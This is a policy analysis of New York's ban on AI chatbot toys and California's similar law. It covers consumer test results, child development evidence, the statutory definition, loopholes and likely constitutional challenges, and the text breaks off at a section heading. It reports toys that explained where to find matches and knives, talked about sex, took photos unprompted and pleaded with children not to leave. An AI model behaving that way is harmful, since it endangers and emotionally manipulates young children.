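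In the 2026 tests, the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, listened constantly too. Daily Voice reported that it also took photographs of a researcher unexpectedly, even in its "Minor Mode", which the company claims prevents new photographs.

It is much less clear how often the data leads to harm. Criminals can copy a voice from as little as three seconds of audio, according to an expert PIRG cited, and have used cloned voices to convince parents that their child has been kidnapped. But PIRG does not describe a case in which the recording came from a toy. The leak of Miko's replies, which two senators identified in February 2026, shows that material from these toys can become public, but it does not show that anyone misused it.

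Conversational guardrails don't address these privacy risks. A toy could refuse to answer every unsuitable question and still send a family's conversations to several companies. The remedies are a button that the child must hold down to talk, early deletion of data and limits on sharing it. An inspector can check most of these measures before a toy goes on sale, which isn't possible with a chatbot's replies.

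### Effects on development

Supporters of the ban worry most about children's development, where the evidence is weakest. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told a Senate committee that if chatbots interfere with the bonds between young children and their caregivers, the consequences are "unknown, but likely damaging". He drew on psychological theories about those bonds, not on studies of chatbot toys.

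Chatbot toys could plausibly affect children differently from older toys. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), a study of how children make sense of AI toys, points out that fluent, human-like speech encourages people to attribute thoughts, intentions and emotions to whatever is speaking. Mattel's talking doll Hello Barbie, which went on sale in 2015, picked its answers from thousands of lines prepared by writers. A chatbot toy can reply to anything a child says, so the illusion that somebody is listening breaks down less often.

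Children do not necessarily believe the illusion, though. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) notes earlier research in which children did not simply accept the characters that AI toys came with. Its own study had 76 second- and third-graders at five elementary-school sites use ToyTalk to design AI versions of toys they already knew. It examined what children imagined for their toys and how they responded when a toy did not behave as they expected. A child who decides what a toy's character should be is doing some of the inventing that critics fear chatbot toys will replace. But this was a classroom activity with a purpose-built system, so it cannot show how months with a shop-bought toy would affect children.

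The evidence of benefits is also indirect. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which an AI chatbot improved elementary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language, and early research suggesting that tailored lessons help college students, but neither involved a toy. They add that researchers see a need for specialised systems with particular educational goals. Today's toys are not systems of this kind.

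Common Sense Media found little evidence that the toys teach children more than books, ordinary toys or conversation do, and the toys made factual mistakes in its tests. It accepted that some toys prompt children to ask questions, and that a better-designed toy could in theory help children's development. Such a toy would have to avoid encouraging dependence, add to human company without replacing it, and make clear that it is a machine.

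Good results from chatbot lessons in school would not automatically apply to toys at home, because a classroom lesson has a teacher and an end time, and a toy on a child's bed has neither. Whether half an hour a day with a talking bear harms a child also depends partly on what that time replaces, and nobody knows whether that is usually a conversation with a parent or another video.

### Whether adult testers caused the failures

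Defenders of the toys can object that small children do not question them the way consumer researchers do, and PIRG largely concedes this about its most shocking result. Murray and colleagues wrote that a child was unlikely to ask Kumma the same sexual questions in the same way, and that the researcher had asked persistently in the most explicit chat. They also mention a *New York Times* report in which a Curio toy said where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns, but only after more aggressive prompting than a young child would probably manage.

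The same doubt applies to other tests. Testers asked a plush cat about the Rohingya, which few three-year-olds will do. Common Sense Media's examples of factual errors include a wrong answer about which element with a double-digit atomic number is most abundant in the Milky Way, a question most adults would also get wrong.

*AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that the toy answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm. The web version's headline called the reply "unprompted", which is easy to misread. The mention of self-harm was unexpected, but the reporter had raised an adult subject first. The reply looks like a safety message triggered by the wrong question.

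Several other failures could happen without an adult trying to trick the toys. A young child might well ask where the plastic bags are, or where else to jump from. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players 17 and over, and began talking about the game when a researcher had only asked it to dance. The Ropet took its photographs unprompted, and the toys pleaded with users who had just said goodbye.

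If 100,000 children each had twenty exchanges a day with a toy that gave a dangerous reply only once in 10,000 exchanges, there would still be 200 dangerous replies a day. Children also repeat words from older siblings without understanding them, and PIRG's main complaint about Kumma was how far the bear would elaborate on a single word.

The tests put the toys under unusual strain, which is a normal way to test a product. The results are good evidence of what the toys can do, but poor evidence of what a typical child hears. Engineers likewise crash cars to learn what happens in a collision, but they don't use the results to estimate how often drivers crash.

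### How often harm happens in ordinary play

The closest thing to a measurement of the danger is a survey of parents. Among those whose children use AI toys, 4% reported that a toy had said something inappropriate and 33% were unsure, according to Common Sense Media. The survey covered 1,004 American parents of children aged 8 or under in the first week of December 2025, according to SSRS, a research firm. Only some of those families had an AI toy, so both percentages are based on a smaller group.

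Common Sense Media compares the 4% with its own 27% and concludes that the "actual rate is much higher" than parents report. The comparison does not support that conclusion because the two figures measure different things. The 4% is the share of parents who noticed at least one bad remark, while the 27% is the share of replies that testers disliked, in sessions where some questions were meant to find weaknesses. The true figure for families may well exceed 4%, but the better reason to think so is that a third of parents did not know.

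One family that tried AI toys for a week reported no worrying remarks, according to News Made Clear's *AI toy gives unexpected self-harm response in BBC test* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the BBC's report. That is consistent with bad replies being rare, but they could still be common enough to matter across many thousands of homes.

### The studies that could settle it

The choice between a pause and a safety standard depends on how often toys that pass a demanding test still give dangerous replies to real children, and on whether even a toy that replies safely changes how children get along with people. Researchers could find out both.

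To measure how dangerous the toys are, researchers could recruit families who already own them and, with their consent, collect complete transcripts, which Curio's app already produces for parents. Reviewers who did not know which toy they were judging would then grade every exchange by seriousness. Rare failures require a large sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a reply that occurs once in 10,000 exchanges, researchers need about 30,000 exchanges. Three hundred children who each had twenty exchanges a day would produce that many in five days. Researchers could then calculate the rate of failures per hour of play, which no product test can provide.

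The second fact needs a comparison group, because children who receive chatbot toys may already differ from other children. Researchers could randomly assign families who were planning to buy a toy to receive the same robot with its chatbot either on or off. Miko's new off switch would make this fairly simple. They could compare the children's language, their play with others and their distress when the toy is taken away. A third group, with a chatbot that helps with reading but does not act as a friend, would show whether companionship itself is the problem.

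If dangerous replies proved very rare in the toys that passed, and children in all the groups developed alike, a standard would protect children about as well as a ban while still letting families buy the toys. If children whose toys had good guardrails became more withdrawn than the others, better filters would not help, and the case for keeping such toys off the market would be much stronger.

Such a trial raises an ethical problem for the youngest children, since researchers would be exposing them to something suspected of being harmful. Starting with older children would reduce the problem but leave the greatest worry, the effect on the youngest, unexamined. Researchers who want to follow a child through the years that matter most would also have to start almost at once, because a child who is three when New York's ban begins in February 2027 will be eight when it ends.

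## Whether the law reaches the right products and sellers

Whether New York's ban covers a toy depends on the toy's design and intended age, not on how dangerous it is. No court has interpreted the ban's wording yet, and the law firms that have explained the companion definition were writing about the 2025 chatbot law, not toys. For now, people have to work out from the text whether a particular toy is legal.

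### The three parts of the definition

The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) joins the three parts of its definition of "AI companion" with "and", so a toy with no memory falls outside the ban. Two law firms, Nelson Mullins and Alston & Bird, list the parts the same way. *New York's chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026), from the news site GeekRadar, applies the definition to toys and also treats the three features as a set.

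The state's October law on chatbots for under-18s supports this reading. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve unsafe features and restricts a chatbot that has "one or more" of them, so lawmakers evidently knew how to make a single feature enough when they wanted to.

The law firm Fenwick's summary, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, makes the definition sound wider by describing it as including models that simulate "human conversation, relationships, or emotional support". Almost any talking toy simulates conversation. But Fenwick then lists the statutory features, and the statute's own wording determines what the law covers.

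A toy may meet the law's memory requirement even if it remembers only within a single session. The statute refers to information on "prior interactions or user sessions", and the "or" suggests that an interaction can be shorter than a session. If so, a bear that remembers at bedtime what a child said ten minutes earlier could meet the requirement even if it forgets everything overnight, so a maker that wipes its toy's memory every night is taking some legal risk. The October law, by contrast, limits one of its rules to information from a previous session or from more than twelve hours before. GeekRadar suggests asking what part of a child's conversation will remain in the toy the next time the child picks it up, but that test could miss a toy that remembers only within a session.

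The second part of the definition requires unprompted questions about emotions. "Are you still sad about your grandmother?" qualifies if the child has not mentioned her that day, but "Which dinosaur do you like best?" does not, because it is not about emotions. When a child says "I had a bad day" and the toy asks why, the maker can argue that the toy was only responding. Miko 3 told a researcher that it would feel "very sad" if the user left, but that does not count because it was a statement. Campaigners object strongly to that kind of pressure, yet a toy could apply it without meeting this part of the definition.

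Most chatbot toys would probably meet the third part, which requires an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user. The statute does not define "personal", but a child's friends, family and worries surely qualify.

All three parts describe what the system is "designed to" do. A maker might argue that it never instructed its toy to ask about feelings and that the language model learned this behavior in training. In response, the attorney general could cite the toy's hidden instructions, its advertising, or evidence that the maker noticed the behavior and kept it.

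Consumer groups designed their tests mainly to find harmful replies and poor privacy, so the results are little help in deciding which toys the ban covers. Curio's toys, including the rocket that did well in PIRG's tests, remember conversations, which counts towards meeting the first part of the law's definition. Press coverage does not mention whether the two toys that did worst, the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny, remember a child or ask about feelings. The ban could therefore remove a toy with good safeguards and leave one with poor safeguards on sale.

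### Five products

If the software in each of the following products meets all three parts of the definition, the law's coverage depends on whether the product is a children's toy with the companion "embedded in or integrated with" it.

The ban covers a plush bear with a removable AI box when a company sells the two together, as FoloToy does. Because the box fits inside the bear and speaks for it, the two are integrated, even if a child can take the box out. If a company sold them separately, the empty bear would be an ordinary soft toy, but the box would be harder to classify. It might itself be a children's toy if the maker intended children to play with it, but it might not be if it were marketed to adults as a small speaker.

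The ban covers a robot even if a parent can switch off its chatbot, because the text has no exception for chatbots that can be disabled. Shipping the robot with the chatbot off would not change that, since the chatbot would still be there for a parent to turn on. A maker would have a better argument that the ban doesn't apply if it permanently cut its New York robots off from the chatbot's servers and left only games and recorded stories.

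A plush rabbit relabelled for ages 13 and up would most likely still be a children's toy, because under the federal definition on govinfo, a label counts only if it is reasonable, and advertising counts too. Contradictory ages in a listing, like those campaigners found on Amazon, would be evidence against the seller.

Toy companies already have to apply similar factors to help determine which products must meet federal lead limits and carry tracking labels as children's products (Federal Register, 2010). A company that had treated its rabbit as a children's product for those purposes would have trouble denying that the rabbit was a children's toy. A robot that really is for teenagers falls outside the ban.

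The ban does not cover a talking robot designed for lonely older people, but it is unclear whether it covers a cute plush pet that appeals to all ages. Federal law defines a "children's product" as one intended "primarily" for children of 12 or under, but its definition of a "children's toy" leaves out "primarily". On the wording alone, a pet that its maker intended for both adults and young children could be a children's toy even if most buyers were adults. The Ropet robotic pet's "Minor Mode" suggests that its maker expects some users to be under 18, though they might all be teenagers.

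The ban does not cover an app on an ordinary tablet, even one with the same character, voice and language model as a banned toy bear. If the app spoke through a plush bear over a wireless link, its AI companion would probably count as integrated with a toy. It is unclear whether the ban covers a children's tablet sold as a plaything with the companion already installed.

The app is the hardest of the five for supporters to explain, because a child could have the same conversation on a screen. People can defend the distinction if they think children trust a soft toy in a way they don't trust a screen, but it makes less sense to a parent who worries only about what the chatbot might say.

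New York's October law fills part of this gap. It applies to chatbots in any form and protects everyone under 18, so it covers the app and the robot for teenagers. It also affects companions for adults, because a company must check that a user is an adult before offering the restricted features. Brinsa (2026) writes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that every user gets "the child's version until proven an adult".

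### Whether a shop "provides" the companion

The ban applies to online and physical retailers, as Hughes reported, but the attorney general can sue only an "operator". The final text of the law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), defines an operator as whoever "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy".

Cluley (2026) wrote in *New York bans AI chatbot toys* that firms that keep selling the toys will face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. This is accurate for a toy maker that runs its own chatbot, but whether it is accurate for a shop depends on what "provides" means in the law.

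In everyday English, a shop that sells a bear with a chatbot inside has provided the chatbot. The toy law's wording gives this reading some support. The 2025 law defines an operator as someone who provides a companion "to a user", while the toy law replaces those words with "in a children's toy", which describes how a shop supplies a chatbot. Lawmakers also banned selling the toys and holding them for sale, so they presumably wanted somebody to be able to stop shops from doing either.

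The case against counting shops as operators is stronger. The toy law's definition of "user" excludes operators, manufacturers, sellers, resellers and distributors, and it would be odd to list sellers separately if they were all operators already. This is not conclusive, because the list also includes "commercial provider", which plainly overlaps with "operator".

The bill's history supports the same conclusion. The March version allowed lawsuits against anyone. Lawmakers narrowed this to lawsuits against "an operator", first in an Assembly print, the New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), and then in the Senate's final text. Courts often assume that lawmakers narrow a clause deliberately. A shop also has no control over the chatbot after it sells the toy.

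The same reasoning applies to online marketplaces. Amazon stores and ships goods for many outside sellers, so it may well hold banned toys for sale and distribute them, but it does not run the chatbots inside them. eBay mostly hosts other people's listings, and it is unclear whether that counts as selling. A retailer that put its own chatbot in a store-brand toy would be an operator.

A model supplier such as OpenAI is probably not an operator either. The 2025 law defines an "AI model" separately, as a component of a larger system. The toy maker turns that component into a companion by adding a character, memory and instructions.

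The gap may not matter much for well-known brands. The attorney general can sue the toy maker, ask a judge to stop it from supplying New York, and wait for shops to sell their remaining stock. It matters more for toys from obscure overseas companies, because the only business the attorney general can easily sue may be the shop or marketplace, which may not be an operator.

Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law also lets the attorney general sue a business that repeatedly or persistently breaks the law, which could include a shop that kept selling banned toys. The court could order the shop to stop and compensate customers, but that section does not carry the toy law's daily penalty. The legislature could close the gap by restoring the March wording. It has already used similar language in the October law, which lets the attorney general sue "any person, within or outside the state".

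### What a violation could cost

The text does not explain how to count violations, so an operator's maximum penalty for the same conduct could vary tenfold. For example, a toy maker that runs its own chatbot might offer two models of bear in each of five New York shops for 30 days and sell 200 bears.

| What counts as one violation | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The company's whole course of selling | 1 × 30 days × $15,000 | $450,000 |
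| Each model | 2 × 30 days × $15,000 | $900,000 |
| Each bear sold, for one day | 200 × $15,000 | $3 million |
| Each model in each shop | 10 × 30 days × $15,000 | $4.5 million |

A daily penalty fits holding toys for sale, which continues from day to day, better than it fits a single sale, which takes minutes. That makes the first, second and fourth methods somewhat more natural than the third. But the law bans both selling toys and holding them for sale, so the attorney general could try to count both.

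At $100 each, the 200 bears would bring in $20,000, so even the lowest maximum is more than 20 times the revenue. A court could impose far less, but the text lists no factors for it to weigh, such as the company's size or whether it knew its toy was illegal. A large maker would probably stop selling rather than risk how a judge would count violations. An overseas seller that never expects to pay has less reason to care about the total.

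### Ways round the ban

The cheapest way for a toy maker to avoid the ban is probably to add a line to the toy's hidden instructions telling the model never to ask about feelings unless the child raises them. The model might not always follow the instruction, but the maker could cite it as evidence of what the company designed the toy to do.

A company might also sell a robot without a companion and add one later by software update. The law bans making, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing and selling chatbot toys, and updating a robot that has already been sold does not clearly fit any of those terms. The attorney general could argue that the company had planned the companion from the start and sold an unfinished chatbot toy. The same wording appears to let companies keep running the chatbots in toys that families bought before the ban.

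A seller could also market the toy as a homework helper and claim the exclusion for research or technical assistance. The exclusion does not require a system to stick to those uses, so a seller could try to claim it even for a homework robot that also chatted about bullying. The October law prevents this because its version of the exclusion applies only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics.

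The October law also limits what a maker gains by removing a feature to avoid the toy ban. It bars companies from giving under-18s a chatbot that either asks unprompted questions about their emotions or uses personal matters they shared in an earlier session. A toy bear that stopped asking about feelings but still brought up a quarrel the child had described last week could escape the toy ban and still break the October law.

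The two laws overlap so much that the toy ban may remove fewer products than its name suggests. A toy that obeys the October law never asks children unprompted questions about their feelings, so it does not meet the toy ban's definition of an AI companion. On this reading, a company could redesign its toy to satisfy the October law and keep selling it in New York throughout the ban. The toy ban would still let the attorney general act against a toy on a shelf before any child has talked to it.

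Neither law deals with some of the advice that alarmed testers, such as where to find matches and how to light them. The October law covers sexually explicit talk and content that promotes self-harm, but not this advice. A toy bear that has no memory and doesn't ask about feelings could give it to a four-year-old without breaking either law.

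## Whether the ban could be struck down or overridden

As of 5 December 2026, no company, trade group or federal agency appears to have sued over New York's toy ban or California's, or publicly threatened to. Two days after the New York signing, The Dispute Index listed as unknown whether any toy company or industry group would challenge the law before it takes effect.

That could change quickly. Technology companies often sue shortly before a state law takes effect and ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the law while the case goes on. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) reports that NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued the state on 13 November over a different law, which will make websites show state-written warnings.

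New York's ban is easier to challenge in court than California's, although California's takes effect first. Only the attorney general can sue under New York's law, so a toy maker can ask a judge to block that one official from enforcing it. California's ban relies on lawsuits by injured people, and a judge cannot stop every possible plaintiff in the state from suing. To challenge the ban, a company would probably have to show that California's attorney general could also enforce it, perhaps through the state's general law on unfair business practices.

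The bans' known critics have objected on policy grounds rather than constitutional ones. Reason Foundation, for instance, made no constitutional argument in its comments on the California bill. The free-speech arguments below come from people writing about chatbots in general. Nobody appears to have publicly made the arguments about interstate trade or federal toy law against either ban. No court has ruled on any of these arguments in a case about a chatbot toy.

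### Whether a toy's replies are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress and the states from restricting freedom of speech. A toy maker could argue that New York's ban violates it by prohibiting a way of talking to children. FIRE, a free-speech group, holds that a person who prompts a chatbot is communicating, and that the First Amendment protects that communication even when software writes the reply. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also defends constitutional protection for AI output.

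It is hard to identify a speaker for First Amendment purposes because no person writes a chatbot toy's replies. But the toy maker chooses the character and writes the hidden instructions, which a judge might compare to designing a video game, whose makers cannot foresee every scene a player will produce. The judge might instead consider the listener's rights, since the First Amendment also protects a right to receive speech, which children have to a considerable extent.

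In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, in a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge said she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, and she allowed the company to raise its users' rights. The law firm Mintz, in *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025), described the decision as the first ruling that an AI model's output is not protected speech, which goes further than the judge did. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

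The First Amendment issue has come up again in a suit against OpenAI. A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University, and she has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Neither case would determine whether the toy ban stands. Both plaintiffs sought to hold a company liable for past harm, whereas New York's law blocks all of a toy's conversations in advance, including harmless ones. A court could hold OpenAI liable for particular replies and still find that a state may not ban a whole category of talking products.

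### A rule about products or about content

New York would answer that it has regulated a product. The New York State Senate's text bans a type of toy but does not prohibit any opinion or penalize any particular reply. A company can still put the same words in a book or an app.

At least one court has accepted a similar argument about social media. Google, TikTok and Meta claimed that the First Amendment protected the way their feeds use data about minors, but the district court disagreed, according to EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief against the companies. EPIC had distinguished choices that express something, such as removing hate speech, from features that merely keep people using a product whatever its content. A toy's memory of a child looks more like the second kind of feature, because it helps hold the child's interest.

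The weak point in this defence is the definition of an AI companion. Two of its three parts, the questions about emotions and the dialogue on personal matters, depend on what the toy talks about. Adding questions about sadness can therefore bring a toy bear under the ban. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law that singles out speech by its subject is based on content even if it favours no viewpoint. California's definition has a similar problem, because it exempts a chatbot in a video game only if the chatbot cannot discuss certain subjects, including mental health and self-harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

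A challenger would also point to the reasons politicians gave for the ban. In December 2025 a federal judge in Texas blocked a law that required parental consent before a minor could download an app. According to Goldman's *Texas Judge Enjoins App Store Authentication Law*, the judge called the law content-based partly because it exempted some favoured non-profits and because Texas had set out to shield minors from speech the state considered harmful. Hochul has likewise said that children were hearing harmful talk from toys, and supporters often cite the bears that discussed sex.

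PIRG's tests therefore help supporters in a legislature but are awkward for them in court. New York's lawyers might do better with Fairplay's argument that an artificial friend can harm a small child even if everything it says is suitable. That argument would give the ban a purpose unrelated to any particular message, but it is the claim with the least evidence.

### How much New York would have to prove

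The amount of evidence New York needs depends on how a judge classifies the law.

| How the judge sees the ban | What New York must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It regulates a product, not speech | A reasonable basis for the law | The ban survives |
| It limits speech, but not because of its content | An important aim, and no substantial burden on more speech than necessary | Uncertain |
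| It limits speech because of its content | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it | The ban probably falls |

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California offered psychological studies linking violent games to aggression, but the court found them insufficient because they showed a correlation and did not prove that the games caused the aggression. The Texas judge also relied on a 2011 Supreme Court ruling against California, according to Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025).

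New York has even less evidence on how chatbot toys affect children's development. Its ban is also stricter in that no shop may sell a chatbot toy to anyone, whereas California's games law let parents buy the games for their children. The improvement in FoloToy's Kumma bear would also help a challenger argue that mandatory testing could protect children without a ban.

New York could argue that the games case was different because people wrote those games, while a chatbot toy generates its own replies. The toy ban also covers younger children, and the toys can encourage a four-year-old to confide in them, which violent games did not do. The state can also keep sexually explicit material from minors, and that power would justify part of the ban.

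The state also gets some help from *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court applied the intermediate test in the table's second row and upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* argues that the decision reaches well beyond pornography and reflects a narrower view of what the First Amendment protects. But the Texas law concerned material that minors have no right to see, and adults could still get it by proving their age. Most of what a chatbot toy says is innocent. New York's October law already forbids chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with minors, so a challenger could cite it as a narrower alternative to the ban.

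### Whether the ban burdens interstate trade too much

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify.

The Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, or from their offspring. Nearly all the affected farmers were in other states and would have had to rebuild their barns to keep selling in California. The court ruled that changing how people did business elsewhere was not enough reason to strike the law down. The justices disagreed about when judges may weigh a state law's burdens against its benefits, but most left some room for doing so.

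New York's toy ban looks less likely to be struck down than the pork law. It treats toy makers inside and outside the state alike, and it applies only to conduct "in this state", so companies can still make and sell the same toys elsewhere. Amazon's decision to remove the toys nationally does not count against the law, because New York did not require it.

A wholesaler might have a better case than a toy maker. The law forbids holding chatbot toys in New York for sale but does not require that the buyer live there. A company with a warehouse in Buffalo could therefore break the law by storing toys there that it sells only in Ohio. The state would struggle to explain how banning this protects New York's children. But a court could exempt such goods and leave the rest of the ban in place.

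### Federal toy-safety law and children's privacy law

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, once a federal safety standard covers a risk of injury, a state generally may not set a different standard for the same risk. The federal toy standard is mandatory, so a toy maker might argue that New York cannot add a ban. That argument works only if the federal standard covers the risks the ban is meant to address.

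Peter A. Feldman, acting chairman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission, told the industry's Toy Fair on 16 February that the commission is "not a content regulator" (Feldman, 2026). He said it has neither the expertise nor the authority to assess mental, emotional or psychological harm, and that it covers physical harm only if a product's physical characteristics or operation directly cause it. That seems to leave out a child who burns himself after a toy bear explains how to light a match.

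If the commission has no power over these harms, its toy standard probably does not already cover them. An agency's inaction also does not normally stop a state from acting. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not block a claim under state law. New York's lawyers can cite Feldman's speech to support the ban, but it is not a binding rule, and a later chairman could disagree with it.

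The speech is less helpful to companies that say existing rules are enough. Feldman said that "mature frameworks" for chatbot toys exist under COPPA and the Consumer Product Safety Act, and that the commission had found no evidence of AI in toys injuring children. But he had just explained that his agency does not deal with what the toys say. Its injury data would not show whether a toy had frightened a child or made one more withdrawn, so the lack of recorded injuries does not answer Fairplay's main complaint.

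Feldman also asked the industry to write standards, and said that requirements become mandatory when the toy standard is updated. In theory, an industry standard on chatbots could become federal law this way and displace state rules on the same risk. But he wants standards that fit the commission's reading of its powers, so they would probably cover hazards such as overheating batteries and not conversation.

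COPPA is little more help to a challenger. It overrides state laws that are inconsistent with its treatment of children's data, but the toy ban does not regulate consent or data collection. A toy maker could argue that the laws conflict because COPPA lets companies collect a child's data with a parent's consent, while New York bans a toy partly because it remembers what the child said. But a company can obey both laws by keeping chatbot toys out of New York, and a federal appeals court held in *Jones v. Google* (2022) that COPPA does not displace state laws consistent with it.

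### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Congress could pass a law that overrides New York's ban. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but several Republican senators objected, Mintz reported, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge, probably with the trade and preemption arguments that look weak against the toy ban.

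The order directed officials to draft a law overriding state AI rules, but told them to exempt child-safety protections. This exemption limits only what the officials may propose to Congress. It does not bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law, although such a suit would seem inconsistent with the administration's stated position.

Several proposals to override state laws followed, none of which appears to have passed:

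- In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It concerned laws related to AI development, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported.
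- A few days later, the White House was offering to support federal online-safety laws, including the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification, in return for blocking state AI laws, wrote Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws but would also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

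Whether a federal law overrode the toy ban would depend on the law's wording. New York could argue that selling a finished teddy bear is not "AI development", since most toy makers pay to use a model that someone else developed. Even if the House draft covered the ban, its override would last only three years. If it began in early 2027, it would end in early 2030, with about two years of the ban left.

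A broad federal override with no exception for child safety would be a much greater threat to the ban, because it would apply even if courts found the ban constitutional. Such an exception is not guaranteed, since the White House's June offer treated federal child-safety rules as a replacement for state laws. Congress could also ban chatbot toys nationally, as one pending House bill would do.

### The rulings that would matter most

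Free speech looks like the strongest legal argument against the ban. It is the only one supported by a close Supreme Court precedent, and New York strengthened it unnecessarily by relying on a definition that mentions emotions. It is still far from certain to succeed, because courts have not decided whether a chatbot's replies are speech.

Courts have recently reached different conclusions about state laws that protect minors online. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce an age-check and parental-consent law while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, Masnick and Gellis criticise the judges in the Ohio case for relying on alarming stories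 and ignoring evidence that the issue is more complicated.

These decisions help New York less than they seem to, because they concern parental-consent laws, which let a child use a service if a parent agrees. New York's toy ban is a flat prohibition that parents cannot waive.

An Arkansas law is more like the toy ban because it prohibited harmful product features outright, barring social media platforms from using designs and algorithms that they knew could have certain harmful effects. A federal judge suspended it in December 2025, finding that it prohibited too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). But the decision does not bind courts in New York, and the Arkansas law covered posts by people, whose speech has a much clearer claim to protection than a toy's.

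Labels, which critics often suggest instead of a ban, can also raise First Amendment problems. In November 2025 a judge blocked Colorado's requirement that social media companies tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms, and NetChoice is challenging New York's website warnings as forced speech. A plain factual notice on a toy's box, such as "contains an AI chatbot", would probably be easier to defend, because courts give states more freedom to require uncontroversial facts about a product.

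The Texas app-store case could have the widest effect. In June 2026 someone asked the Supreme Court to set aside an appeals court's order, apparently in that case. The order, reproduced in the *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026), discusses the weaker protection the Constitution gives to commercial speech. If the Supreme Court treats controls on what minors can download as rules about commerce, New York could argue that controls on what shops can sell them are too. If it agrees with the trial judge that such controls are rules about content, and if a toy's replies count as speech, the toy ban will be at serious risk of being struck down.

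New York's legislature could amend the ban before that ruling. It could remove the references to emotions and personal matters and define a banned toy by its design, for example by whether it remembers a child and starts conversations without being asked. The ban would then cover more toys, including some that only teach, but it would depend less on what a toy says.

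## What other states, Congress and other countries are doing

New York was the second state to ban chatbot toys, after California. Most action by other governments also came before Hochul signed New York's law on 24 November 2026. By then, a congressman had introduced a bill to ban the toys nationally, Britain had begun reviewing its toy-safety rules, and the European Union had adopted new ones. Since the signing, the clearest reaction elsewhere in the United States has come from campaigners who want more states to pass bans.

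### California's ban

State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, introduced SB 867 on 5 January 2026, two months before Gounardes introduced his bill in New York. New York's legislature passed its bill in early June, and California's took its final votes on 31 August. Newsom signed SB 867 on 10 September, the day after it reached him, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). Padilla's office had already called the bill "first-in-the-nation". It became law before New York's only because Hochul took almost six months to sign hers.

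LegiScan lists nine Democrats and two Republicans as sponsors of the bill. Assemblymember Carl DeMaio cast the only floor vote against it in either house.

Legislators changed the bill's age limit before passing it. Padilla's first version covered toys for children of 12 or younger, the limit New York later chose. In February he raised it to cover everyone under 18, and on 27 August, four days before the final votes, the Assembly lowered it to under 16, which is the limit in the law. Padilla's statement in the last legislative analysis still gives the limit as 18, and his office's announcement gives both 16 and 18.

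In arguing for the bill, Padilla cited the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. That may explain why Padilla wanted to include teenagers, since an age limit of 12 would have left out a boy of Setzer's age. But Setzer was using an app, so his death is better evidence for rules on companion apps than for a ban on toys.

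California's law gives an end date, 1 January 2031, but no start date. Laws in the state normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, unless legislators mark them as urgent. Legislators did not mark this one as urgent, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026). The ban should therefore run for four years from 1 January 2027.

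California's toy ban was a small part of a larger package of laws, which also covered age checks and social media companies' liability for harm to children. DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site, gave the ban one sentence in its report on the package. Newsom also signed a wider law that regulates chatbots on screens rather than banning them, and OpenAI praised it for pairing "strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

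### How the California and New York bans compare

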